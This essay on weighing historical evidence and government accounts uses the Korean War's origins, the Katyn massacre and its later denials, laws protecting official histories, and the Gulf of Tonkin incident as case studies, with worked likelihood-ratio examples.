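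Shtykov's report of 26 June describes the attack. The North Korean army gathered near the parallel between 12 and 23 June, following a General Staff plan. Divisional commanders were told the day and hour of the attack on 24 June, and operations began at 4:40 the next morning. Soviet advisers had helped plan the attack and scout the ground, but Shtykov noted that the North Koreans commanded their troops badly once the advisers had withdrawn. Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's eventual successor, said in memoirs published in 1970 that Stalin pulled the advisers back at the last minute because he feared the enemy would capture them. The secret report and the memoir agree on this odd detail, which makes both considerably more credible.

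### Scoring the two accounts

| Claim | Truman and the early histories | Revisionists, especially Cumings in 1990 | After the releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacked on 25 June 1950? | North Korea | An open question | North Korea, in a planned offensive |
| Who took the initiative? | Stalin | Korean leaders | Kim |
| Who authorized the attack? | Stalin | Perhaps nobody outside Korea | Stalin, with Mao's consent |
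| What were the deeper causes? | Soviet expansion | A Korean civil conflict | A Korean civil conflict, in a country that outside powers had divided |

The traditional account was right about the attack and Stalin's authorization, while the revisionists were right about the initiative and mostly right about the causes. A model that fully adopted either account would have been wrong about a good deal.

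Who launched the offensive is a separate question from who fired the first shot. Commanders who received a start time on 24 June were not reacting to something that happened on the 25th. But Mark Caprio points out in *Neglected Questions on the “Forgotten War”* that most scholarly books on the war's origins, including Stueck's, do not identify who fired first. According to Stueck, Stalin agreed to Kim's idea of beginning on remote Ongjin to create uncertainty about who had started the fighting, so some of the ambiguity that historians later debated was probably intentional. A model can be very confident that North Korea launched the invasion and much less confident about the first shot.

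The evidence that Kim took the initiative is strong, but not all accounts agree. The Russian historian Gavril Korotkov reported an interview in which a Soviet general, Nikolai Lomov, recalled Stalin reprimanding Kim in February 1950 for not being ready to invade, which would suggest that the pressure came from Moscow. Weathersby found no firm evidence of a meeting that February, and several North Korean memoirs agree with the 1966 history that the plan was Kim's. She suggests that Stalin may have scolded Kim in April, after approving the attack, to make sure he prepared properly. Her explanation fits the telegrams better, since in January Kim was making the requests and Stalin was urging caution.

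Cumings's 1990 volume did worst on whether Moscow authorized the war. Kim asked Moscow for permission to form divisions and sell bonds, so he is very unlikely to have started a war without asking. He also could not easily have fought one without Soviet help. Yu Song-chol, a retired North Korean general, said that Soviet advisers drafted the invasion plan and that he translated it into Korean in May 1950.

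Documents can do less to settle the deeper causes, but they count heavily against Truman's version. Soviet planning papers from September 1945 proposed a joint trusteeship over Korea, with Soviet military control of two ports and an island, rather than a takeover of the whole country. Weathersby concludes that Stalin wanted to keep Korea divided until early 1950, and that he approved Kim's plan only once he believed the United States would not intervene. If so, the invasion was neither a test of American resolve nor the first step in a wider assault.

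The conflict between the two Koreas was violent well before June 1950. Each government intended to unify the country under its own rule, and the United States refused to give South Korea offensive weapons because it feared that President Syngman Rhee would invade the North. Caprio cites American intelligence figures of 17 South Korean and 130 North Korean soldiers killed in a single week that April. Yet "civil war" is also an incomplete description, because the Soviet Union and the United States had drawn the line that divided the two sides. Matray quotes Weathersby's judgment that the war's origins lie mainly in that division and in the policies of the two occupying powers.

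Writing before the archives opened, Marshall Shulman came close to the truth about Stalin's part in the decision. He suggested in 1963 that Stalin had "probably" approved a plan that others were pressing on him, though he wrongly thought those others were the Chinese. But he distinguished approving the war from wanting it, which most authors on both sides had not done. A model could have done the same in 1990 by giving a fairly high credence to Soviet approval and a much lower one to Soviet initiative. North Korea's army relied on Soviet arms, which made it likely that Moscow had agreed to the war but was little evidence of whose idea it was.

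### Cumings's reply

Cumings answered in a letter dated July 1995, which the *Bulletin* printed with Weathersby's response. He argued that the documents were a selection from a much larger archive, and that Yeltsin had given them to Seoul because he wanted South Korean help for the Russian economy. This is a reasonable worry about any official release. Weathersby replied that, judging by the file and page numbers, the collection included most of what the Presidential Archive held on the subject. The important gaps were in April to June 1950 and October 1950, and many of the released papers were unflattering to Moscow. Her answer largely resolves the suspicion that someone had picked papers to invent a Soviet role, though the missing documents could still change the details.

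Cumings also read the telegrams as showing two hotheaded Korean governments, each hoping the other would attack first, and two great powers holding them back. He thought each government knew that its patron would help only if the enemy seemed to have started the fighting. Weathersby agreed that leaders on both sides had hoped to win their patron's support by provoking an attack, and that Cumings had been right to suspect that something was planned for Ongjin. But she objected that he left out the end of the story, when in 1950 the Soviet Union decided to support its client's war and the United States did not.

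Cumings and Weathersby also disagreed about what the captured North Korean papers could prove. Cumings had found evidence of plenty of trade with the Soviet Union in them, but no proof of the "utter" dependence that Weathersby described. Weathersby pointed out that the North Koreans had left these papers behind when they abandoned Pyongyang. Anything important enough to remove or burn was missing, which is why the collection contains nothing about planning the invasion. A historian can learn a great deal from such an archive, but the lack of documents about Moscow's part in the planning is very weak evidence that Moscow played no part.

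Cumings concluded that nobody could reliably say who started the war without North Korean, South Korean and Chinese archives and American intelligence files. Weathersby agreed that a full understanding required all of these, but said the Russian files had already resolved some important questions and that it was "simply dishonest" to pretend otherwise. The accusation is harsh, but she had the better argument. Unopened archives are a reason to doubt a claim only if their contents could plausibly change it, and it is hard to imagine a file in Seoul showing that Stalin had not approved the attack.

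Cumings accepted the documents as evidence, whereas someone engaged in denial would have dismissed the whole collection as forged. He even used them to dispute Pyongyang's account of the war. In 1953 Kim had blamed the war on Pak Hon-yong, a southern communist who had supposedly promised that the southern population would rise up, and had him tried and executed. Cumings wrote that the telegrams disproved that story, because they showed Kim telling Shtykov in January 1950 that southern partisans would not decide the matter.

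He has not changed his mind about the larger issue. In the 2024 interview he calls it "purely political" to say that the communist side alone was responsible for the war, and he dates its beginning to April 1948, when an uprising began on the island of Jeju. By that definition, the Soviet telegrams have little bearing on how the war began. The definition is defensible, and it draws attention to years of violence that Truman's account left out. But how the war began in that sense is a different question from what happened in June 1950, and a model should make clear which one it is answering.

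### What Stalin wanted

The files have settled less about Stalin's reasons than about any other part of the story. In 1993 Weathersby suggested that Stalin wanted to keep China dependent on him. If North Korea took the South, the United States would probably protect Taiwan, and Mao would have to keep relying on Soviet aid. She said that the conclusive documents had not yet appeared.

In a letter published in Russia in 2005, Stalin claimed that the Soviet delegate had deliberately stayed away from the Security Council when it voted to defend South Korea. He wrote it on 27 August 1950 to Klement Gottwald, the president of Czechoslovakia, who had asked the reason for the absence. Stalin said it was meant to give the Americans "a free hand" to commit more foolishness. The United States was now distracted from Europe, he wrote, and if it also ended up fighting China, it would be unable to wage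 a world war for some time.

In *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War*, Donggil Kim and Stueck draw opposite conclusions from the letter. Kim takes it as a sign that Stalin approved the invasion because he wanted the Americans to get stuck in Asia. He argues that Stalin had little need to make excuses in late August, since North Korea was still winning. Stueck thinks Stalin was reassuring a nervous ally. Stalin had something to justify, because he had kept his delegate away against his aides' advice and then reversed himself in August. In April, Stalin had also told Kim Il Sung that the Americans were unlikely to intervene and had insisted on a quick victory.

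Stueck's reading is more convincing, partly because of a telegram Stalin sent Shtykov on 1 July, before he had anything to explain to Gottwald. In the telegram, which Weathersby translated, Stalin wrote that the attack must continue, because the sooner the North took South Korea "the less chance there is for intervention". He would hardly have written that if he had wanted intervention. The Gottwald letter is good evidence of what Stalin wanted an ally to believe in August, but much weaker evidence of what he had intended in April. A model that came across only the letter could easily treat it as decisive because it was new and dramatic.

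### What is still closed, and what governments teach

North Korea's archives remain closed. They might show who in Pyongyang opposed the war, what Kim told his colleagues about Stalin's promises, and what happened on Ongjin before dawn on 25 June. The Soviet record of the April talks is also missing. Members of the Russian declassification committee told researchers that further papers on that spring's preparations were not in the Presidential Archive and that nobody had located them. These records could change what historians believe about motives and details. They are much less likely to overturn the findings that the North attacked and that Stalin approved, because several kinds of evidence from different sources support both.

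The releases have had little effect on the official accounts in Pyongyang and Beijing. North Korea still calls its invasion a counterattack, and according to Shtykov's report, it told its troops the same thing before they moved. Their officers read them an order from the defense minister saying that the South had violated the 38th parallel and that they were to counterattack. The report also says that their commanders already knew the day and hour of the attack.

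China's official histories still describe the outbreak of the war as a Korean civil war. The state's name for the conflict, the War to Resist US Aggression and Aid Korea, directs attention to October 1950, when Chinese troops entered, and away from who started the war in June. Revisionist historians also use the phrase "civil war", so a model that counts how often it appears could mistake a government's evasion for support from historians.

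## What a government's own account is worth: the Katyn massacre

North Korea's account of its own invasion is false, but ignoring everything governments say about themselves would be a mistake. A government often holds files that nobody else can read, so it may be the only party that knows what happened, but it may also have a strong motive to mislead. Its account is evidence only to the extent that the government would have given a different one if the facts had been different.

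Suppose people accuse a government of a massacre. If it is guilty, there is a 0.95 chance that it will deny the charge and a 0.05 chance that it will admit it. If it is innocent, the chance of a false confession is only 0.001, so it is almost certain to deny the charge. The likelihood ratio of a denial is 0.95 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.95, so someone who began with a credence of 0.5 in the government's guilt should lower it only to 0.49. The likelihood ratio of an admission is 0.05 ÷ 0.001, or 50, which should raise the same person's credence to 0.98. Repeating the denial every year for half a century adds almost nothing, because anyone who heard the first one could have predicted the rest.

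These numbers are illustrative, and the right ones depend on the government. One that faces a free press and independent courts might deny only half of the crimes it has committed, so its denial would lower a credence of 0.5 to 0.33. An admission is weaker evidence when it does the speaker little harm. If a new regime would admit half of its predecessor's real crimes and 5 percent of those its predecessor was falsely accused of, the ratio is 10. Governments also admit things selectively, so the parts of an admission that hurt the government are more credible than the parts that protect it.

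Over eight decades, governments in Moscow have denied responsibility for the Katyn massacre, admitted part of it, then the rest, and begun to take the admission back.

### The missing officers

Soviet troops invaded eastern Poland in September 1939, under Stalin's pact with Hitler. The NKVD, the Soviet secret police, put captured officers, policemen and officials in three camps, at Kozelsk, Starobelsk and Ostashkov, and questioned them all winter. *The Katyn Controversy* (Fischer, 1999), a history for the CIA's journal, describes the questioning as a way of choosing who would live. On 5 March 1940, Stalin and other members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, approved a proposal by the NKVD's head, Lavrenty Beria, to shoot the men in the camps and other Polish citizens held in prisons. The NKVD killed almost 22,000 people in April and May. *Kłamstwo katyńskie* ("The Katyn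 Lie") (Wasilewski, 2024) reports that it buried 4,415 of them in Katyn forest, near Smolensk. Most of the dead were reservists, and many had been doctors, lawyers, engineers or teachers in civilian life.

Nobody outside the Soviet state could see the paperwork, but families noticed that the prisoners' letters had stopped. Owen O'Malley, Britain's ambassador to the Polish government in exile, based much of his analysis on this fact in a despatch of 24 May 1943, which the website Katyn Files reproduces. Prisoners in the three camps had sent many letters until the end of March 1940. After that, families heard only from about 400 men whom the NKVD had moved to another camp.

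Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in 1941 made Poland and the Soviet Union allies, and Polish officials started asking for the return of their officers, whom they needed to command a new army. General Sikorski, the Polish prime minister, handed over a list of 3,845 names. Soviet officials replied at various times that they had released the men, that the men were perhaps in Germany, or that they had no information.

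German troops had occupied the Smolensk region since July 1941. In March 1943 they began digging at Katyn, and on 13 April Berlin radio announced that the Germans had found the bodies of Polish officers whom the Bolsheviks had murdered in 1940. Two days later, the Soviet Information Bureau answered that the prisoners had been doing construction work west of Smolensk in 1941 and had fallen into German hands.

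The lack of letters was strong evidence against the Soviet answer. If some 10,000 officers had been alive until the summer of 1941, at least one family should have received a letter in over a year. The NKVD could have banned letters, so complete silence was possible. Suppose the chance of silence was 1 in 50 if the men were alive and close to 1 if they were dead. Silence was then about 50 times as likely if they were dead, and this estimate doesn't depend on trusting the Germans. The timing of the Soviet answer was also suspicious. If the Germans had captured the men in 1941, Soviet officials could have said so when Sikorski asked. They made that claim only after the Germans had opened the graves.

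### Why people distrusted a true announcement

The Germans were right about who had killed the prisoners, but people had good reasons not to trust their announcement. Josef Goebbels, the propaganda minister, hoped the news would split the Soviet Union from Britain and the United States. He would have been tempted to make the same announcement if German troops had done the killing. Suppose the chance of the announcement was 0.9 if the Soviets were guilty and 0.6 if the Germans were. The ratio of those chances is 1.5, so the announcement should raise a credence of 0.5 in Soviet guilt to only 0.6. Many people in 1943 would have started well below 0.5, since Germany was murdering civilians and prisoners all over occupied Europe.

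Berlin tried to get around this by taking foreign journalists, an international commission of medical experts, a Polish Red Cross team and captured Allied officers to the graves. O'Malley wrote that their evidence "would normally be highly suspect", because the inspections took place under German control and the results arrived by German radio. He still thought the findings were at least partly sound. One of the captured officers, the American colonel John Van Vliet, concluded that the Soviets were responsible and wrote a report after he got home in 1945. His account was far more credible by then, because Germany could no longer punish or reward him.

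Some of O'Malley's arguments were weaker. He thought that the German army seldom murdered prisoners of war, and that a mass execution of officers would therefore have been out of character. But a huge number of Soviet prisoners had already died in German hands. His case did not depend on this argument, however, and he wrote only that he was inclined to think the Soviets had killed the men, though he did not know for certain.

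His own government had already chosen its policy. Churchill complained in a message to Stalin in late April that the Poles' charges seemed to "countenance atrocious Nazi propaganda". According to *Germans find bodies at Katyn*, he also told Anthony Eden, his foreign secretary, that there was no use "prowling morbidly" round three-year-old graves. In 1944, President Roosevelt's envoy George Earle reported that the Soviets were guilty. Roosevelt replied that he was convinced the Germans were, and forbade Earle to publish. Britain and the United States needed the Red Army, so they would have avoided blaming Moscow whoever had killed the Poles. Someone who counted governments in 1944 would have reached the wrong answer, with three allies on one side and the Nazis on the other.

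People who distrusted Goebbels had a reason to ignore his announcement, but not to believe the opposite. They should have gone back to the letters. A language model that has learned from many texts that Nazi propaganda was false could easily make the same mistake.

### The Burdenko commission

The Red Army retook the area in late September 1943. According to Wasilewski, Soviet security officers then spent more than three months preparing the graves and the witnesses before any public inquiry began. They planted papers from the first half of 1941 on the bodies to suggest that the men had still been alive then. One was a card dated 20 June 1941 in the name of Stanisław Kuczyński, who was not among the Katyn victims. The officers threatened local people with prosecution for collaborating with the Germans, and a peasant named Parfen Kiselev retracted what he had told the German investigators.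 Boris Menshagin, the mayor of Smolensk under the occupation, refused to testify falsely and remained in prison until 1970.

The official commission, led by the surgeon Nikolai Burdenko, first met on 13 January 1944 and issued its findings on 24 January. It cited more than 100 witnesses, forensic examinations and documents from the graves, and concluded that the Germans had shot the Poles in the autumn of 1941. Two days before publishing its findings, it showed its exhibits to foreign reporters and to Kathleen Harriman, the American ambassador's 25-year-old daughter. She and three American journalists accepted its conclusion. She later withdrew her support in testimony to a committee of Congress.

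The security services had arranged the testimony and tampered with the graves, so the commission's evidence only appeared to have the variety that Miller requires of a trustworthy consensus. In his example, tobacco companies similarly paid for every study. The security services could have produced much the same report whoever had killed the prisoners, so the number of witnesses it cited adds very little support to its conclusion.

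### Nuremberg, Washington and London

Unlike a bare denial, the Soviet account contained details that could be checked, and these eventually damaged it. At Nuremberg, where the Allies tried leading Nazis in 1945 and 1946, Soviet prosecutors added Katyn to the charges. The Soviet account blamed a unit under a "Colonel Arnes", evidently meaning the German officer Friedrich Ahrens. The defense showed that Ahrens had not been in the area when he was supposed to have directed the shootings. The tribunal's judgment did not mention Katyn, which the human rights organization Memorial (2025) describes as a rejection of the Soviet attempt to shift the blame. The tribunal did not find the Soviets guilty either, and it had no power to try them. But the charge failed even though one of the judges was Soviet and few people wanted to defend the Nazi defendants, which suggests that the charge was weak.

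The United States investigated the massacre again during the Korean War. In September 1951, the House of Representatives set up a committee under Ray Madden, which heard 81 witnesses, examined 183 exhibits and took more than 100 depositions. In 1952 it concluded that the Soviets were responsible. Its members had political reasons to reach that conclusion. Both parties wanted the votes of Americans of Polish ancestry, and one congressman called Katyn a possible "blueprint for Korea". The verdict alone was not much better as evidence than the Soviet denial, but the testimony was far more valuable because anyone could read it and compare the witnesses' accounts.

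Major General Clayton Bissell, an intelligence chief, suppressed Van Vliet's report in 1945. He later told the committee that embarrassing the Soviet Union would have been against American interests while the United States still needed its help against Japan. His testimony is easy to believe because it reflected badly on his own government.

Moscow replied with what Wasilewski considers the largest propaganda campaign in the history of the Katyn lie. The Politburo approved it on 29 February 1952, and governments across the Soviet bloc joined in. They reprinted or paraphrased the Burdenko findings, so their newspapers added nothing to the original report.

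British governments said as little as they could. In October 1945, a member of Parliament asked whether Britain would help bring the killers before an international tribunal. The minister pointed out that the victims were Polish and the site was on Soviet soil (Hansard, 1945). A historian writing in Times Higher Education calls the Foreign Office's position an "Open Verdict with an unspoken presumption of Soviet guilt". Rohan Butler, the Foreign Office's official historian, confirmed that presumption in a review in the early 1970s, during a dispute over a Katyn memorial in London. *Privately, of course, there is no reason to doubt that the Russians* (Długołęcki) examines the gap between what officials believed and what they said.

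O'Malley had seen the problem in 1943. He wrote, in a passage that the International Churchill Society quotes, that Britain had been obliged to "restrain the Poles from putting their case clearly before the public". It was June 1989 before a minister, William Waldegrave, told Parliament that there was "substantial circumstantial evidence" of Soviet responsibility (Hansard, *Katyn Massacre*). For four decades, anyone relying on British official statements would have thought the government was undecided, when its officials had mostly made up their minds.

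Historians did not have to be so diplomatic. Janusz Zawodny, a professor in the United States, published *Death in the Forest* in 1962 and blamed the Soviets. Fischer calls it the standard scholarly work.

### The admission and the order

The Soviet leadership kept to its account well into glasnost, Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness. In November 1988, it announced a memorial at Katyn to Polish officers and 500 Soviet prisoners whom the Germans had supposedly shot together in 1943. Burdenko's commission had given a different date. A few months later, three senior officials warned Gorbachev that "time is not our ally".

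On 13 April 1990, the Soviet Union admitted that the NKVD had killed the officers. According to *Władze ZSRS przyznają się do mordu katyńskiego*, a page by Poland's Institute of National Remembrance, the Soviet statement named Beria and his deputy Vsevolod Merkulov as the culprits. Gorbachev also gave the Polish president, Wojciech Jaruzelski, lists of prisoners whom the NKVD had sent from the three camps. Wasilewski notes that the compilers of these lists had avoided stating what the transports were for.

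This admission was close to the illustrative case with a ratio of 50. It did the Soviet Union great harm, and it is hard to see why an innocent government would have made it. But blaming Beria and Merkulov did very little harm, since the party had shot both men in 1953. It also protected Stalin's Politburo, and with it the party that Gorbachev still led. Fischer thinks Gorbachev had almost certainly read the execution order by 1989.

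President Boris Yeltsin released that order in October 1992. The file contained Beria's proposal, signed by Stalin, and the Politburo's decision of 5 March 1940. Yeltsin used the release to criticize Gorbachev, his bitter rival. His admission was therefore weaker evidence than one that only hurt the person making it, and people could reasonably ask whether the papers were genuine. Physical evidence supported them. Between 1991 and 1996, investigators dug near Kharkiv and at Mednoye, where the NKVD had buried prisoners from the other two camps. German aerial photographs from the war, which a CIA analyst had studied in 1981, showed that the ground at Katyn had changed before the Germans arrived, but the area of the graves had not changed during the occupation.

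Polish institutions have an interest in this history too. Wasilewski works for the Institute of National Remembrance, a state body, so his account is close to an official one. His account is credible on the central question mainly because the most important documents came from Moscow and incriminate the Soviet leadership.

### Did the archives overturn a consensus?

Whether archives proved everyone wrong about Katyn, as people often say, depends on who counts as everyone, and especially on which historians could say what they thought.

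Historians in the Soviet bloc could not safely blame the Soviet Union for Katyn. A 1975 Polish censors' instruction forbade blaming it for the officers' deaths. Wasilewski writes that researchers have verified more than 100 cases in which the Polish authorities punished people over Katyn. In 1953, a military court sentenced a priest, Jan Lech, to ten years in prison for allegedly collecting testimony for the Americans. As late as 1985, the authorities prosecuted three people in Tarnów who had laid flowers for the dead. Soviet officials also removed Katyn from maps and reference books. Historians under these governments would have blamed Germany or kept quiet whatever they believed, so their apparent agreement was worthless as evidence.

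Western historians were free to publish, and the sources indicate that they mostly held the Soviets responsible long before 1990. Zawodny's book was the standard work. *Liquidate the Problem*, a 1966 review in The Spectator, said that the "broad facts" had become known since the war and that many people had missed only the details. The Foreign Office's historian agreed.

This consensus fell short of Tucker's ideal because the specialists were few and many had personal ties to Poland. Zawodny had fought in the Polish underground. But they drew on varied evidence, including the missing letters, the Soviet government's changing explanations, the medical findings, and testimony from people who disliked the Germans as much as the Soviets. Miller's condition, that different kinds of evidence should support the same claim, is a better guide to the strength of the case than the number of people who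 supported it.

So the archives confirmed the consensus among free historians on who committed the crime and refuted an official account. They also corrected some details and added others.

| Question | Western view before 1990 | After the releases and excavations |
|---|---|---|
| Who killed the prisoners? | The NKVD, in spring 1940 | The same |
| Who gave the order? | Presumably the Soviet leadership, but nobody had the document | Stalin and the Politburo, on 5 March 1940 |
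| How many died? | Usually about 15,000 | Almost 22,000 |
| Where were the men from the other two camps? | Uncertain | In graves near Kharkiv and at Mednoye |
| Where did the NKVD shoot the men buried at Katyn? | In the forest | Possibly in Smolensk, at the NKVD headquarters and a slaughterhouse, though some may have died in the forest |

In 1985, a model that relied on historians who were free to publish could have been very confident that the Soviets were guilty, though it should have been less sure about the number of victims and the chain of command. A model that averaged the statements of governments would have called the case disputed.

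### Taking the admission back

In November 2010, the State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, declared that Stalin and other Soviet leaders had directly ordered the massacre. The resolution called it a crime of "the Stalinist regime" (von Twickel, 2010, *Duma Blames Stalin for Katyn Massacre*). Only the Communists voted against it. This admission was selective too. According to *Duma Państwowa potępia zbrodnię katyńską* (2010), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, the deputies chose their words to avoid legally clearing the victims' names or opening the way to compensation claims.

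Denial had already returned by then. From 1995, the writer Yuri Mukhin argued that the Germans had killed the officers and that the papers Yeltsin released were forgeries. Other authors followed him. By 2020, according to a poll that Wasilewski cites, 43 percent of Russians who had heard of the massacre blamed the Germans and 26 percent blamed the Soviets. Ten years earlier, slightly more had blamed the Soviets.

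The Russian state has been less consistent than these authors. In 2023, a Communist deputy, Nikolai Ivanov, complained that a new school textbook attributed the massacre to the NKVD. He claimed that the Nuremberg tribunal had "convincingly proven" German guilt, although its judgment never mentioned Katyn. Charter 97's *Russia To Review Assessment Of NKVD Crimes In Katyn* (2023) reports that the Duma's speaker set up a working group to consider revising the official assessment. Wasilewski notes that German guilt is no longer the only permitted version, as it was in Soviet times.

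In April 2024, the Smolensk office of the FSB, Russia's security service, declassified documents that seemed to support the old account. The state news agency TASS described them as reports from 1944 and 1945 by Smersh, Soviet military counterintelligence. Two Poles who had served in a German labor battalion told their interrogators that banknotes from the graves looked new and that most of the bodies looked recent. Both men were held by an army that punished collaborators, and its government had already announced who was guilty, so they would probably have said the same thing whether or not it was true. The Polish fact-checking site FakeHunter's *Soviets killed Polish officers in Katyn* goes further, saying Soviet investigators fabricated such testimony and extracted it by torture.

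One of the witnesses, Boleslav Smektal, is easier to believe. He said that German officials had told him what to report before he visited the graves, and that they had coached the Russian witnesses he met there. That would have been typical of Goebbels's methods, but propagandists can also coach people to tell a true story. The release shows why a model shouldn't assume that newly declassified papers are reliable. The 2024 papers came from an investigation whose conclusion was decided in advance, unlike the 1992 papers, which officials wrote for their own use while they were planning a crime.

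These documents later became part of an exhibition. The Russian Military Historical Society, a state body that Vladimir Putin founded in 2012, opened "Ten Centuries of Polish Russophobia" in Moscow in October 2025. On 10 April 2026, three days before Poland's day of remembrance, it reopened the exhibition outside the Polish cemetery at Katyn. The organizers say it shows that "a German trace is evident" in the killings (Notes from Poland, *Russia installs exhibition on Polish Russophobia outside Katyn cemetery*, 2026). Izabella Saryusz-Skąpska, who heads an association of victims' families, called the choice of time and place "disgusting malice" (Lezon, *Moscow sparks outrage with 'Polish Russophobia' show at Katyn massacre site*, 2026).

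There is good reason to think Moscow's retreat doesn't weaken the case for Soviet guilt. Piekara (2026), in *„Polska rusofobia” i Katyń*, reports that the Russian foreign ministry linked the renewed doubts to Poland's hostility toward Russia in recent years. Polish policy in the 2020s has no bearing on who shot prisoners in 1940. If a government would withdraw a true admission during a quarrel as readily as a false one, the withdrawal has a likelihood ratio of about 1, meaning it is almost no evidence about whether the admission was true. The signed order and the graves near Kharkiv are as good evidence as they were before. A model that gave the most weight to the latest official statement would have been more accurate in 2010 than in 2026.

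The day before the exhibition opened at Katyn, Russia's Supreme Court declared Memorial an extremist organization. Memorial's researchers had spent decades documenting Stalin's crimes. The ruling makes future agreement among historians in Russia less informative, even when they are right.

### Laws that protect an account of the past

Some governments also punish people who contradict an official account. Since 2014, it has been a crime in Russia to deny facts that the Nuremberg judgment established, or to spread knowingly false information about Soviet actions in the Second World War. A 2021 law forbids publicly equating the Soviet leadership's aims and actions with Nazi Germany's. Supporters of these laws say that the Soviet Union lost some 27 million people defeating Nazism, that foreign politicians now belittle their sacrifice, and that the dead can't defend themselves. They also point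 out that other European countries punish denial.

Grief on that scale deserves respect, but Russian courts have used the law against claims that are largely true. In 2016, a court in Perm fined Vladimir Luzgin 200,000 rubles for sharing an article that said the Soviet Union and Germany had jointly attacked Poland in 1939. Soviet troops did invade Poland, sixteen days after the Germans, which is how the NKVD came to hold the men it shot at Katyn. In 2025, prosecutors used a law about commemorating the Soviet victory to have Polish military emblems removed from a monument at Mednoye. The Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs objected to the removal in its *MFA statement on devastation of Polish monument at War Cemetery in Miednoje* (2025).

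China has had a law protecting "heroes and martyrs" since 2018, and since 2021 insulting or slandering them has carried a prison sentence of up to three years. Communist Party leaders argue that the Soviet Union collapsed partly because it let people discredit its history, and that mocking dead soldiers hurts their families and the nation. In 2022, a court sentenced the journalist Luo Changping to seven months in prison for a post about a film on the Korean War. He had mocked Chinese soldiers who froze to death at their posts and remarked that few Chinese people reflected on whether the war was justified. The joke was cruel, and it is understandable to want to protect the soldiers' families from it. But if doubts about a war can count as an insult to those who died in it, historians in China can't safely ask whether their country should have fought.

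France has punished Holocaust denial since 1990, and Germany has had an explicit ban since 1994. Defenders of these laws say denial is a way of spreading hatred, because it accuses Jews of having invented the murder of their own families. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that freedom of opinion does not protect a factual claim that is demonstrably false. Some of the strongest objections have come from historians. In 2005, a group of French scholars petitioned against such laws because they thought neither parliament nor the courts should define historical truth. One of them was Pierre Vidal-Naquet, whose parents died at Auschwitz and who had spent years refuting deniers.

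A ban on dissent also makes agreement less useful as evidence, as in the invented border war, but this matters very little for the Holocaust. Historians in Britain and the United States, where denial is legal, have reached the same conclusion as historians in Germany. The German law also protects an account that condemns Germany, whereas the Russian and Chinese laws protect accounts that flatter the state. A state is about as unlikely to protect a false account that condemns it as to confess to a crime it did not commit.

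The contrast also exists within Europe. In 2018, Poland made it a crime to blame the Polish nation for Nazi crimes, though it dropped the criminal penalties within months. Czech law bans the denial of communist crimes as well as Nazi ones, and Wasilewski reports that in 2023 a Czech court convicted Josef Skála, a Communist politician, for blaming the Germans for Katyn. His conviction is not evidence that he was wrong about Katyn, although he was.

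When a law protects an account of history, a model should look at what historians write in places where the law does not apply. These historians support the account of the Holocaust that German and French law protects. On the Korean War, most of them identify North Korea as the attacker, which Chinese textbooks do not.

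## Historians in the minority: the Gulf of Tonkin incident

Americans were legally free to dispute their government's account of the Gulf of Tonkin incident in August 1964, but at first very few did. It is hard to know how much weight to give so few dissenters. Somebody rejects the accepted account of almost every famous event, and most of these people are wrong. But Goldman's formula shows that a few people can outweigh many, so a model can't decide which account to believe just by counting the people on each side.

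### What makes dissent worth hearing

A dissenting historian who has read the records or interviewed the people who were there may know things that the majority doesn't. Method matters too, and a historian who discusses documents that contradict their view deserves more trust than one who leaves them out. Dissenters can also copy one another, just as members of a majority can.

Dissent is much more valuable if it includes specific claims that somebody could check. Someone who says "This message is about a different battle" could be proved wrong as soon as the message becomes public, whereas "The government is hiding something" is safe to say whatever the archives contain. Good dissenters also explain how everyone else went wrong. If hundreds of careful people believe something false, there is normally a reason, such as a misleading document they all relied on. If a dissenter can't suggest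 a reason, the simplest explanation for the disagreement is that the dissenter is mistaken.

Mere suspicion of governments does badly on these tests, even though governments do lie. Suppose a writer rejects 90 percent of false official accounts but also 60 percent of true ones. He is only 1.5 times as likely to reject a false account as a true one, so if an account had a 10 percent chance of being false, his rejection should raise that to only about 14 percent. Over his career he will still have spotted many lies, and people may remember those better than his false alarms.

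### The attack of 2 August

In 1964 the United States was running two operations off North Vietnam. Destroyers on "Desoto" patrols listened to radio and radar signals, while South Vietnamese commandos raided the coast in fast boats under an American plan called OPLAN 34A. In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, Robert Hanyok found no direct operational link between the two. He wrote the study as a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. But North Vietnam could hardly have known that the operations were separate.

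On the night of 30 July, commandos fired on two islands while the destroyer Maddox was in the area. On the afternoon of 2 August, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats chased the Maddox. Their orders conflicted. Naval headquarters in Haiphong had told them not to attack by day, and Hanyok thinks headquarters had lost control of the boats. The Maddox fired three warning shots before a real battle began, and American jets soon joined it. The Johnson administration never reported the warning shots and insisted that the North Vietnamese had fired first. All three boats got home, one with four dead, and the Maddox had a single bullet hole.

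Nobody disputes that this battle took place, but the government misled the public about its background. According to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told President Johnson in a recorded call that the commando raids had undoubtedly had a bearing on the attack. On 6 August he assured senators that the Navy "was not aware of" any South Vietnamese actions. People were right to distrust McNamara, but his dishonesty about the raids was only weak evidence about whether a second attack had taken place.

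### The report of 4 August

A second destroyer, the Turner Joy, had joined the Maddox by 4 August. Early that evening, an American listening post at Phu Bai in South Vietnam warned that North Vietnam might attack the ships that night. The weather was stormy, and each ship had a broken radar. At about 9:40 p.m. they opened fire on contacts that appeared on their remaining radars for a few sweeps and then vanished. Over the next two hours, the Turner Joy fired more than 300 rounds, and the crews reported over twenty torpedoes. Officers eventually realized that the sonar operators had been hearing the ships' own propellers, whose noise bounced off the rudders whenever the ships turned sharply.

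Patrick Park, who ran the Maddox's gun radar, refused to fire at one target until he knew where the Turner Joy was. In an account quoted by The New York Review of Books, he recalled that when the Turner Joy turned on its lights, it was in his crosshairs, 1,500 yards away. James Stockdale, a Navy pilot, flew low over the ships for more than 90 minutes and saw "nothing there but black water and American firepower".

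Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two destroyers, soon had doubts as well. He radioed that freak weather and "overeager sonarmen" might account for many of the reports, and advised a complete evaluation before any further action. In a later message he said he was certain the first ambush had been real but called the rest confusing. When McNamara asked Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the commander in the Pacific, whether there might have been no attack, Sharp admitted there was a "slight possibility".

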